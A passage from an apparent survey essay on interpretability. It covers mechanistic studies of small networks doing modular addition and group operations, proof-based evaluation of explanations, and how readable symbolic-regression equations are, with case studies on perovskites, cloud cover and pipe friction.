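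The Pizza fails on the example above. The numbers 10 and 4 sit opposite each other on a 12-hour clock, so their midpoint is the centre, the extra factor is zero, and all twelve candidates score zero. The second wave does not help, because the two numbers are also opposite at frequency 5. For 11 + 3, which also makes 2, the factor is 0.5 and the right answer scores highest. A 59-hour clock has no exactly opposite numbers, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the equal-weight network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 33%. With three circles it reached 91%, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

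With each circle in that network isolated, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have found 75% encouraging and attributed the rest to noise.

### Whether the two procedures are one

Two studies from 2025 argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of the same procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 11 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. Each remainder rules out most of the candidates, and only 2 fits both.

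A clock with a prime number of hours, such as 113, cannot be split into smaller clocks this way. On their account, each frequency instead picks out a group of candidates that lie close together on its circle, and the right answer is the only one in every group. They prove that the number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies on a 113-hour clock. If the scores are sums of equal waves, the theorem implies that five random frequencies have at least an 80% chance of scoring the right answer more than 0.5 above every other candidate on a clock of that size.

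Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. If a network followed the Clock, its activity after the attention step should lie on a ring, with one point for each sum. But in the supposed Clock network, the activity entering the hidden units filled a disc, as it did in the Pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock could work in theory but does not arise in practice.

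If the two 2025 studies are right, the best-known account of a network's procedure got a central step wrong, despite everything Nanda and colleagues measured. Their description of the waves and the final scores would still hold, but the network would not form the angle sum in the way they described. However, the two studies share their lead authors, and Zhong and colleagues did measure a difference at the output. The right answer's score depended heavily on the distance between the inputs in the Pizza network, and much less in the other network.

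The analysis by He and colleagues may help to reconcile these findings. They studied simpler networks without attention, on a 23-hour clock. Each hidden unit's contribution contains the square of the Pizza's distance factor. But when every frequency is present and the units are evenly spread, the distance factors add up to the same total for every pair of unequal inputs. The final scores then take only a few values. For 3 + 5, in suitable units:

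| Candidate answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 8, the right answer | 10.5 |
| 6 (twice 3) and 10 (twice 5) | 4.75 |
| every other answer | −1 |

A network could resemble the Pizza algorithm in its hidden units but much less so at its output. This leaves the question open for the transformers, which use only a few frequencies.

The table can also be used to predict that the network's second choices are the doubles of its two inputs, which nobody could get from $(a+b) \bmod 23$. The derivation assumes hidden units that square their input, whereas the trained network used ReLU. To justify this assumption, He and colleagues replaced ReLU with other functions after training. The network still got every sum right with squares or absolute values, but its accuracy fell to about 4%, the same as guessing, with a linear function or a cube.

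Whether there is one procedure or two therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues describe a template that leaves open how a network computes each wave, and they acknowledge that very different circuits could fit it.

### Three accounts of shuffling

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine shuffles. Five cards can be shuffled into 120 orders, and any two shuffles in a row have the same effect as some single shuffle. Mathematicians call a system like this a *group*, and the hours of a clock also form one under addition.

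Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the rotation account to all finite groups. On their view, the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a square grid of numbers. It multiplies the matrices for the two shuffles, then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer. If the candidate is right, the matrices cancel and the sum of the diagonal entries is as large as possible. For clock addition, the matrices are rotations and this sum is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, twice the score from before. In a network trained on shuffles of five cards, two such terms accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and removing the rest left the loss unchanged.

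Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for a trivial case that tracks whether a shuffle is even or odd. They found hidden units that in effect follow one card. Suppose a unit checks whether the fifth card ends up first. The first shuffle moves that card to some place, and the second shuffle moves whichever card is in a certain place to the front. The fifth card ends up first exactly when those two places are the same.

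The unit adds two numbers, one for the place where the first shuffle puts the fifth card and one for the place from which the second shuffle takes its front card. For places one to five, the first number is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and the second is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. If both places are the second, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. If the first shuffle moves the card to second place but the second shuffle takes its front card from third, the sum is −2 + 0 = −2. The sum is zero only when the places match, which means that the fifth card ends up first. Because ReLU also turns −2 into zero, the network needs further units with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such checks, one for each combination of card and final place, identify the whole shuffle.

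If this account is right, reversing the signs of both shuffles' numbers should not affect accuracy, but reversing only one should destroy it. Across 128 networks, accuracy stayed at 100% in the first case and fell to 0% in the second. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should remove the confusion about negative sums, and it did reduce the loss. Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits their own equally well, and they could not reproduce the rest.

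Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. In the main case, a network uses five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and each shuffle moves these points among themselves. The matrices in the first account describe these movements. The groupings in the second account arise because many shuffles move a given point to the same place. Each hidden unit belongs to a pair of points, so a complete set takes 25 units.

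That number explains why the networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size, a puzzle from the earlier work. The second kind needs at least ten points, and hence 100 units.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that Wu's group knew could not fit the card-following account, and the results went in the same direction as the original ones. They conclude that such tests can provide strong evidence against an account but only weak evidence for it.

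### Turning an account into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with less work. They therefore turn an explanation of how the network works into a proof that it has at least a certain accuracy. They judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how close this minimum is to the true accuracy. Shorter proofs leave out detail about the network, so they tend to guarantee a lower accuracy.

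They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their account of these networks is simple. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, so the largest dominates, and the network copies whatever has the most weight. They wrote 102 proof strategies that use this account to different degrees. Four of them show the pattern:

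| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million lists | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement for adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the way a single attention layer combines its inputs to show that if the network is right on certain simpler lists, it must be right on the original one. This makes the proof about four million times shorter than the first, while lowering the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points.

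The shorter proofs guarantee less because a proof must cover the worst case for anything the account leaves out. If an account approximates several parts of a network, each with a small error, the proof must allow for all the errors pushing in the same direction. In one case, Gross and colleagues had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

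Wu and colleagues used this test to compare accounts of the shuffling networks. Their program builds an idealised network that follows an account exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. It then proves a limit on the residual, the difference between the real network's scores and the idealised ones, as physicists can for the ideal gas law. If the right answer's lead is larger than that limit, the real network must be right too.

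The card-following account gave a guarantee of 0% for all 100 networks. The unified account averaged 50.4%, with about half the networks near 100% and the others near zero. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for checking every input. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many departed from the unified account in specific ways, such as lacking units for some pairs of points. In the 55 networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

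So the proofs showed that the researchers understood only about half of their networks, although every network had the features that the two earlier accounts describe. The card-following account could still be right despite its guarantee of 0%. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, someone has to translate an informal account into a proof, and a better translation might have guaranteed more. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it favors accounts that are both accurate and simple, whereas removing parts of a network tests only whether an account is accurate.

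### Mathematics that the researchers already had

These descriptions draw on theory that mathematicians had long known, namely how to break a function on a clock into waves and how to represent shuffles as matrices. The researchers could prove that the procedures they described give the right answers, which easily meets Rowan and Doostan's demand for a derivation, at least for the step from the procedure to the answer.

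The researchers also knew from the theory what to look for, as the particle physicists did from the concept of invariant mass. Someone who had never thought of arranging the numbers on a circle would have seen only grids of weights. Stander and colleagues note that they had a small network, access to every possible input, and a well-studied task. They still found the work difficult, and they disagreed with an earlier team that had studied the same kind of network.

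That disagreement arose despite a link to theory. Matrix multiplication provably solves the shuffling task, and the Clock procedure provably adds, but these proofs don't show whether a given network carries out either procedure. Most tasks that people use large networks for have no comparable theory.

### How far this reaches in larger models

The analysis of modular addition took a lot of manual work, and so did the first compact proofs, which someone had to write separately for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to automate the proofs. It uses *crosscoders*, which re-express a network's activity across many layers as a combination of a few active features. In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful limits on the error within individual layers but no useful guarantee for the whole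 model. The reconstruction was also worse in later layers. Putting reconstructed activity back into the model recovered more than 90% of the first layer's contribution to its predictions, but only 13% of the last layer's.

Other researchers limit their claims to a narrow task or a small range of inputs. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used a program to check claims about how a language model the size of 2019's GPT-2 closes quotation marks and brackets. To allow this, he removed one component of the model, replaced some attention heads (units that each direct attention separately) with short programs, and readjusted how the model reads their results, so the proofs apply to the altered model. The account of quotation marks needed only three connections, but the account of brackets was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads.

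*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) handles pretrained transformers. It proves that a mechanism observed on one input, such as an attention head that tracks a repeated word, also operates on all inputs within a set distance of that input, but it gives no guarantee for inputs farther away.

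## How complicated an equation can be before specialists cannot follow it

If Søgaard is right that no small model is inference-opaque, a short enough equation should always be clear. Most programs that search for equations assume something similar, because they measure readability by counting symbols. *GESR* (2026) counts the nodes of the expression tree, and *GENSR* (2026) counts every symbol in the final equation. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* suggests that equations beyond roughly 10 or 20 nodes may already be hard to interpret.

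Counting the nodes in an equation's expression tree treats all symbols alike. The quadratic $7x^2+3x+5$ has 11 nodes and $e^{\sin\sqrt{x}}$ has only 4, but most people would find the quadratic easier. Another measure, which penalises functions inside functions, makes $e^{\sin\sqrt{x}}$ nearly 4,000 times as complex as the quadratic. In *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024) doubt that figure too, objecting that neither kind of measure is based on an account of how people analyse an equation.

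### Closed form is no guarantee

Symbolic regression returns equations in *closed form*, which combine variables and constants using arithmetic and familiar functions such as sines and exponentials. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar point out that a neural network of any size is also in closed form if its activation function is the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Written as an equation, a network with two inputs and two hidden units takes 31 nodes, which is under the length limit of 80 in *GESR*'s tests.

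A formula can also be harder to read than the relation it describes. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar ran PySR on measurements of the stress in a piece of aluminium as it stretches. An engineer can read the plotted curve at a glance: it rises in a straight line while the metal is elastic, then bends where permanent deformation begins. The shortest formulas fitted badly. One with 18 nodes accounted for 97% of the variance:

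$$y = 168\cos\big((7.23-\cos(e^{-421x}))(x-2.03)\big) - 88.1$$

Hardly anyone could find the elastic part of the curve in this.

Instead of limiting length, they propose two rules for building a model that stays transparent:

1. Any function of a single variable is transparent, because a reader can plot it. Applying such a function to a transparent expression gives another transparent expression.
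2. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two transparent expressions gives a transparent expression, provided they have no variables in common.

The ban on shared variables lets a reader study the parts separately. In $4x(1-y)$, with $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, both factors can be large at once, so the result can be anything from 0 to 4. In $4x(1-x)$, one factor shrinks as the other grows, and the result never exceeds 1. A reader who considered these factors separately would wrongly conclude that the result could reach 4. The small sigmoid network breaks the rule because both hidden units use both inputs.

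Rewriting can sometimes repair a violation. One physics formula for a shift in frequency is

$$\omega = \frac{1+v/c}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}\;\omega_0,$$

where $v$ is a speed and $c$ the speed of light. The speed appears twice, but the whole fraction depends only on $v/c$, so a single plotted curve can replace it. The curve rises steadily and grows without limit as $v$ approaches $c$.

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar report that 86 of the 100 equations in the Feynman database, a standard collection of physics formulas, can be written in a form that follows the rules. This suggests that the rules allow most textbook physics. It is weaker evidence that they match what people can follow, since physicists presumably understand the other 14 equations too.

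Their own models mix symbols with plotted curves. In one test, the task was to predict the temperature of water after heating, given its mass $m$, its starting temperature $t_0$ and the energy supplied $E$. They generated the data from known physics. PySR's best equation had 40 nodes, with cosines inside logarithms inside cosines, and accounted for 87% of the variance. Their model accounted for 99.9%:

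$$t = s_1\!\left(\frac{E}{m} + s_2(t_0)\right)$$

The curve $s_2$ is almost a straight line. The curve $s_1$ rises, stays flat at 0 °C while ice melts, rises again, stays flat at 100 °C while water boils, and rises again. The length of the first flat stretch gives an estimate of 78.85 calories to melt a gram of ice. The true figure in the data was 79.72.

People can misread a formula even when it obeys both rules. Makke and Chawla got the effect of age backwards in their invented formula for disease risk, $x_1(1-e^{-x_2})$, which obeys both. Specialists can also follow equations that break the rules. For example, a specialist can work out where the pollutant builds up from the pollutant equation, even though the concentration and its slope each appear twice in it.

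### How linear models and decision trees lose their clarity

In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) starts with models that almost everyone considers clear and looks for what makes them so. He considers only whether people understand the function a model computes, not the model's inner workings or how well it matches the world.

A linear model adds up the separate contributions of its inputs. Each coefficient is the amount the prediction changes when its input increases by one unit, and this amount is the same whatever the values of the inputs. Someone who knows how much an extra bathroom adds to the predicted price of one flat therefore knows how much it adds for every flat.

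A decision tree's output jumps, its inputs interact, and its output in one region cannot be used to predict its output in the next. A small tree is still clear, though for a different reason than a linear model, because a few yes-or-no questions are enough to describe each region. Räz concludes that people grasp a linear model from the bottom up and a tree from the top down.

A linear model becomes hard to grasp as a whole as inputs are added. A decision tree with many possible inputs can stay clear if it uses only a few of them, but a tree that keeps growing can match any finite set of data exactly, and is then as complicated as the data.

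Räz lists four things that affect how well people understand such models: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how irregularly the output responds to a single input, and how the inputs interact. Søgaard could count the number of inputs as size, but irregular responses and interactions are harder to reduce to size. The four also trade off against one another. A small tree can involve interactions among many inputs and still be clear, because the interactions are only chains of simple questions. Räz therefore doubts that any single score can measure a model's interpretability, as a node count is meant to do.

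When an equation becomes too complicated to read, people can still treat it as a black box. Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, applied explanation methods, including SHAP, to equations that symbolic regression had found in data from 100 physics formulas. They did this partly to test the methods, since the right answers can be worked out from the known formulas. But they complain that researchers call these equations interpretable while measuring little except their length. Writing a model as an equation is not enough to make it clear if people still need SHAP to find out which of its inputs matter.

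### A short rule with unforeseeable results

Some equations are easy to read but have consequences that nobody can predict. A standard example is the *logistic map*, which takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1, replaces it with $4x(1-x)$, and repeats. The rule has seven nodes, and its graph is a single arch. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. The table compares this sequence with one that starts a billionth higher.

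| Steps | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.300000001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0434219 | 0.0434214 | 0.0000005 |
| 20 | 0.9418 | 0.9412 | 0.0005 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

The difference roughly doubles with each step, on average. Thirty doublings multiply it by about a billion, so a difference of $10^{-9}$ becomes as large as the numbers themselves.

This is a problem for the rule that any function of one variable is transparent. The result after 30 steps depends only on the starting value, so it is transparent under this rule, but its graph has more than 500 million arches. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that some one-variable functions may be hard to interpret.

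Equations for rates of change can have the same problem, including those that SINDy finds. The Lorenz system consists of three:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z$$

A reader can see from the equations what makes each variable rise or fall at a given moment, but not that, for the usual constants, the solution loops irregularly around two centres.

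Søgaard could reply that thirty repetitions of a rule make a large model. In the case of the logistic map, he has a better reply, because there is a short explanation of its behaviour. Write $x$ as $\sin^2\alpha$. Then

$$4x(1-x) = 4\sin^2\alpha\,\cos^2\alpha = \sin^2(2\alpha),$$

so each step doubles the angle, and after $n$ steps the value is $\sin^2(2^n\alpha)$. Doubling the angle also doubles any error in it. Someone who knows this can say why, in general, the rule gives the outputs it does, so the rule is not inference-opaque. She still cannot foresee the thirtieth value unless she knows the starting value extremely precisely.

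The logistic map therefore does not refute Søgaard's hypothesis, but it does refute the stronger claim that anyone who can read a short equation can see how it will behave. It also limits what Humphreys can expect from analytic solutions, because the map's solution explains its behaviour completely but makes forecasting no easier. Replacing the 4 with 3.9 leaves the rule just as short and still chaotic, but nobody knows a comparable formula for its results, so this version comes closer to being a small opaque model.

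### Which formulas people find easy

In *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012), participants copied out 25 expressions and rated how easy each was to understand. They rated longer and more deeply nested expressions as harder. A weighted sum of features such as size and depth had a correlation of 0.96 with the ratings. However, the ratings only show how hard the expressions felt to participants, who may have been wrong about what they had understood.

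In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tested understanding directly by asking 334 people eight multiple-choice questions each. Most of the participants were recruited through universities and social media. Half of the questions were about a formula's output. One asked which of four numbers was closest to $(5x_1+1)/\cos(x_2-3.14)$ when $x_1=8$ and $x_2=6.28$ (the answer is −41). The other half were about a formula's behaviour, such as whether it stays within bounds as one variable changes. Participants also stated how confident they were.

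The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence and fitted an equation to the result, as a percentage:

$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_f - 4.5\,n_c$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of nodes, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_f$ the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and $n_c$ the length of the longest chain of such functions nested inside one another. Adding a variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points. Putting a sine around an existing cosine lowers it by 8.6, about as much as adding nine or ten variables.

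So nesting matters far more than length, as critics of node counts would expect. But the fitted equation accounts for only about half of the variance in the scores, so much of what makes a formula easy or hard for people evidently depends on something other than these four counts.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) repeatedly asked 61 engineering students to choose the more interpretable of two formulas in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*. A small neural network learned each student's preferences and guided a search for new formulas. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means no relation, the average difference was 0.13 between the rankings learned from two students, and 0.25 between a student's ranking and one based on formula length. Some pairs of students disagreed much more.

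For simple formulas, it made little difference whether the search had minimised length or followed the student's preferences. For more complex formulas about house prices, students preferred the personalised results by about 20 percentage points. For formulas about credit risk, which were almost entirely arithmetic, they slightly preferred the length-minimised results. Length seems to be an adequate measure when formulas contain few nested functions.

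### Whether a readable model helps its users

The best-known experiments on readable models appear in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In them, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models' rounded predictions agreed on nearly all of them, so only the presentation varied.

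The small model's equation has 9 nodes and the large model's has 33. People who saw the small equation were best at guessing what the model would predict, and those who saw the large one were worst, doing worse even than people who saw no coefficients.

The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they set an absurdly high price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients could have spotted the cause, but they corrected the price less than people who did not see them. The same pattern appeared among 750 new participants when prices were scaled down to ordinary American levels.

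Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people. When they added a note about the unusual apartments, the disadvantage essentially disappeared. In another experiment, people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the coefficients corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. So readers can overlook an error even when a formula makes it obvious, especially if nothing prompts them to think about the case first. Rudin's team, which found errors by reading its models of the electrical grid, had much more time and knowledge than these participants.

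In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, using either a decision tree two or three levels deep or a linear formula with three or six inputs. The size of the tree or formula had no significant effect, perhaps because even the larger ones were small.

The form of the explanation mattered more. When people could see the explanation, those with the tree predicted 78.7% of the mushroom classifications correctly, and those with the linear formula predicted 65.6%. For wine, where the relationships are closer to linear, people working from memory predicted 72.3% correctly with the formula and 63.9% with the tree. This fits Räz's view that linear models and trees are clear in different ways. People did worse when they had to change one input so that the network would reverse its decision. For wine, they succeeded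 43.6% of the time with the formula and 26.8% with the tree.

People can predict a model's outputs without being able to state its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 23 people who received fully correct explanations predicted at least 80% of an AI system's outputs. Of these, 12 could state the system's rule, nine stated a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Many of these experiments only asked people for outputs, so they may overstate how many could explain a model.

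Complexity measures also predict people's preferences poorly. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), 73 people compared solutions to combinatorial problems and tended to prefer the simpler ones. But the complexity measures accounted for only about 8% of the variation in their choices, even though most people had consistent preferences.

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. The engineering students did not know what the variables in their formulas stood for, and Virgolin and colleagues call the absence of experts their study's main limitation. *SRBench++* (2025), a comparison of twelve symbolic regression programs, does include interpretation by a domain expert.

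Experts may be able to follow longer equations than these results suggest, because they can treat a familiar group of symbols, such as $E^2-p^2$ for the square of the invariant mass, as a single unit. This helps less with an expression like the one for aluminium, whose parts would all be unfamiliar even to an engineer.

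## What specialists gain from equations that no theory explains

Scientists who publish a fitted equation know what its variables stand for, unlike most of the people in those experiments. Four recent equations, about crystals, clouds, pipes and galaxies, show how much specialists can learn from a formula that nobody can fully derive. Researchers fitted all four to data rather than to a network's outputs, so there is no network that the equations need to match.

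### Which compounds form perovskites

Researchers use perovskites, crystals with the formula ABX$_3$, in solar cells and catalysts. A and B are positive ions, and X is a negative ion such as oxygen or chlorine. Six X ions form an octahedron around each B ion. The octahedra join at their corners, and the larger A ions fill the gaps. Many compounds with the right formula crystallise in other structures, so chemists want to predict which ones are worth trying to make.

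Since the 1920s they have mostly relied on the chemist Victor Goldschmidt's tolerance factor, which needs only the radii of the three ions:

$$t = \frac{r_A + r_X}{\sqrt{2}\,(r_B + r_X)}$$

It follows from geometry. If the ions are hard spheres that touch, the repeating cube of the ideal crystal has an edge of $2(r_B + r_X)$, and the diagonal of each face is $2(r_A + r_X)$. A square's diagonal is $\sqrt{2}$ times its edge, so the spheres fit exactly when $t = 1$.

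Bartel, Sutton and colleagues (2018), in *New Tolerance Factor to Predict the Stability of Perovskite Oxides and Halides*, tested this factor on 576 compounds with known structures. Even with the best cut-offs, it classified only 74% correctly, and only 33% of the iodides. They then used a search method called SISSO to go through about three billion formulas built from the ions' radii and charges, and chose

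$$\tau = \frac{r_X}{r_B} + n_A\,\frac{x}{\ln x} - n_A^2,$$

where $x$ is the ratio of A's radius to B's and $n_A$ is the charge of A. A value below 4.18 indicates a perovskite. This formula classifies 92% of the compounds correctly, including 91% of the iodides. It was right for 94% of the 116 compounds that the researchers had kept out of the search.

They discuss two compounds that Goldschmidt's factor cannot tell apart. The table uses standard ionic radii, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre).

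| Compound | $r_A$ | $r_B$ | $r_X$ | $n_A$ | $t$ | $\tau$ | Perovskite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaAlO$_3$ | 1.36 | 0.535 | 1.40 | 3 | 1.01 | 1.79 | yes |
| NaBeCl$_3$ | 1.39 | 0.45 | 1.81 | 1 | 1.00 | 5.76 | no |

For LaAlO$_3$, $x$ is 2.54 and the calculation is $2.62 + 3 \times 2.54/\ln 2.54 - 9 = 1.79$. A chemist can also see the problem with NaBeCl$_3$ from its ratio $r_X/r_B$, which is 4.02, so the beryllium ion is too small to hold six chloride ions apart.

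Specialists can also interpret the logarithmic term. The fraction $x/\ln x$ is smallest when $x$ is about 2.7 and grows without limit as $x$ approaches 1. The formula therefore counts against compounds whose A and B ions are nearly the same size, and Bartel and colleagues note that these compounds tend to form other structures.

Bartel and colleagues find the role of the charge $n_A$ "more difficult to parse", because its effect on $\tau$ depends on the relative sizes of A and B. When A is 2.7 times as large as B, raising its charge from 1 to 2 lowers $\tau$ by 0.28, which favours a perovskite. When A is only 1.5 times as large, the same change raises $\tau$ by 0.70. They have no derivation for this reversal, for the logarithm or for the cut-off of 4.18. The data do not determine these details either. A search from a shorter list of quantities returned a quite different formula that was right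 89% of the time, and a search from a longer list returned another that was right 90% of the time.

Goldschmidt's factor is derived from geometry but is much less accurate. Bartel and colleagues explain that geometry shows only whether the ions could fit into a perovskite, not whether some other structure would be more stable. An equation derived from theory can still be inaccurate if the theory leaves out much of what decides the outcome.

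They also applied $\tau$ to 918 double perovskite formulas, which have two kinds of B ion, and it classified 91% correctly. Always answering "perovskite" would have been right for 95%, because 868 of the 918 are perovskites. They then used $\tau$ to screen more than 500,000 candidates and picked 23,314 promising compounds that nobody had yet made.

Later researchers have refitted the factor without explaining it. *ML-guided screening of chalcogenide perovskites as solar energy materials* (2026) again used SISSO to fit a new factor, this time to a set of compounds that includes chalcogenides such as sulfides and selenides. It used different radii for the larger negative ions.

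### How much of the sky is cloudy

A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes that may be 80 kilometres wide, so it needs a formula for the cloudy fraction of each box. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, looked for one in simulations detailed enough to represent individual storms. Neural networks picked the five most useful inputs out of 24, and symbolic regression then searched for equations in those five. With rounded constants, the equation they chose is

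$$f = 0.44 + 1.16h - 0.0145\,\theta + 2.03h^2 + 0.00066\,\theta^2h + 0.2\,s^2(s+3) - \frac{1}{\frac{q_c}{1.16} + \frac{q_i}{0.31} + 1.06}$$

- $h$ is the relative humidity minus its average of 0.60.
- $\theta$ is the temperature minus its average of 257 kelvin, or −16 °C.
- $s$ is the change in relative humidity per kilometre of height.
- $q_c$ and $q_i$ are the milligrams of cloud water and cloud ice per kilogram of air.

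The model replaces values of $f$ below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, and it assigns no cloud to a box without water or ice.

The equation accounts for 94% of the variance in cloud cover, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. A network with the same five inputs accounts for 96%, and one with all 24 inputs has a typical error of 5.5 points. Grundner and colleagues also retuned three existing formulas to the same data. Two of them, including the one in the German climate model ICON, did worse than plain weighted sums with just as few constants. The third, the Xu–Randall scheme, was the best of the models with only two constants but reproduced the spread of cloud cover less well than the new equation.

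A meteorologist can interpret most of the terms. Near average conditions, one more percentage point of humidity adds about 1.2 percentage points of cloud cover, and one degree of warming removes about 1.5. The fraction at the end of the equation reduces cloud cover when there is little water or ice. It subtracts 10 points with 10 milligrams of water and no ice, but only 3 with 10 milligrams of ice and no water. Grundner and colleagues partly derive this difference. In the detailed simulations, small patches of air rarely hold much ice, so a given amount of ice must be spread over more of them.

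The term $0.2s^2(s+3)$ is more surprising. It adds 80 percentage points to cloud cover when $s = -2$, meaning that humidity drops by 20 percentage points over 100 metres. This happens at the top of marine stratocumulus, the low sheets of cloud that form over oceans beneath a layer of warm, dry air. Climate models tend to miss these clouds because they are thin. But the term turns negative when $s$ is below −3, and at −4 it would remove all cloud. The researchers doubt that this has a physical cause, although such steep drops are rare.

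Reading the equation also exposed a fault. Its derivative with respect to humidity is $1.16 + 4.06h + 0.00066\,\theta^2$, which at average temperature is negative when the relative humidity is below 32%, so the equation predicted more cloud cover as such air dried. Grundner and colleagues corrected this by setting a minimum humidity in the formula, which affected about 1% of cases and did not reduce accuracy. Their 24-input network had a similar fault at humidities above 95%, and they say it would be difficult to correct in the same way.

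No theory explains the equation as a whole. The terms in humidity and temperature are the start of a series expansion, which can approximate almost any smooth function near average conditions. The cubic term came from the search. The researchers tested how well the equation transfers to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that draws on observations. Without refitting, every model accounted for less than 15% of the variance. The table gives the mean squared error, in squared percentage points, after refitting.

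| Model | Refitted to one column of air at one moment | Refitted to 100 columns at 1,368 moments |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | 148 | 62 |
| Network with five inputs | 200 | 29 |
| Network with six inputs | 200 | 25 |

With very little data, the equation learns more than the networks because it has few constants to adjust, but the networks do better as data accumulate. Refitting made the constants that scale cloud water and ice about six times larger and shrank the stratocumulus term by 87.5%. On the ERA5 data, the researchers could drop that term with no loss of accuracy. They warn that the original simulations distort shallow clouds, so the most interesting term in the equation may partly reflect that distortion.

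Follow-up work has tested the equation in a climate model but has not derived it. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, put the equation into ICON. The model's radiation balance was far from observations, so they tuned 24 of its parameters. Cloud-cover errors then fell by 76% over the Southern Ocean and by 15% worldwide, compared with an automatically tuned version of ICON with the old formula. The largest gains came in regions with low marine cloud, which is some evidence for the stratocumulus term. When they warmed the model's sea surface by four degrees, the clouds changed in physically plausible ways, although nobody can yet check this response against observations.

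### Friction in rough pipes

Engineers need to know how much friction slows the flow in a pipe. In the 1930s, Johann Nikuradse glued sand grains of different sizes inside pipes and measured the friction, and researchers still use his data. According to *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024), specialists have stressed that, more than eight decades later, nobody knows how friction depends on the flow's speed and the wall's roughness.

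They do know two limiting cases. Let $C_f$ be the friction factor, $\varepsilon/d$ the height of the roughness divided by the pipe's diameter, and $Re$ the Reynolds number, which is speed times diameter divided by the fluid's viscosity. In smooth pipes, friction follows the Blasius law and is proportional to $Re^{-1/4}$. In very rough pipes at high speeds it follows the Strickler law and is proportional to $(\varepsilon/d)^{1/3}$. The physicist Nigel Goldenfeld combined the two:

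$$C_f\,Re^{1/4} = G\left(Re^{3/4}\,\frac{\varepsilon}{d}\right)$$

Here $G$ is a single curve that researchers fit to the data, so measurements from pipes of different roughness should all fall near it. If $G$ is constant, the equation becomes the Blasius law. If $G(x)$ is proportional to $x^{1/3}$, the right-hand side is proportional to $Re^{1/4}(\varepsilon/d)^{1/3}$, so $Re$ cancels and leaves the Strickler law.

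Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, recovered this formula from Nikuradse's data with PySR and then found a more accurate one:

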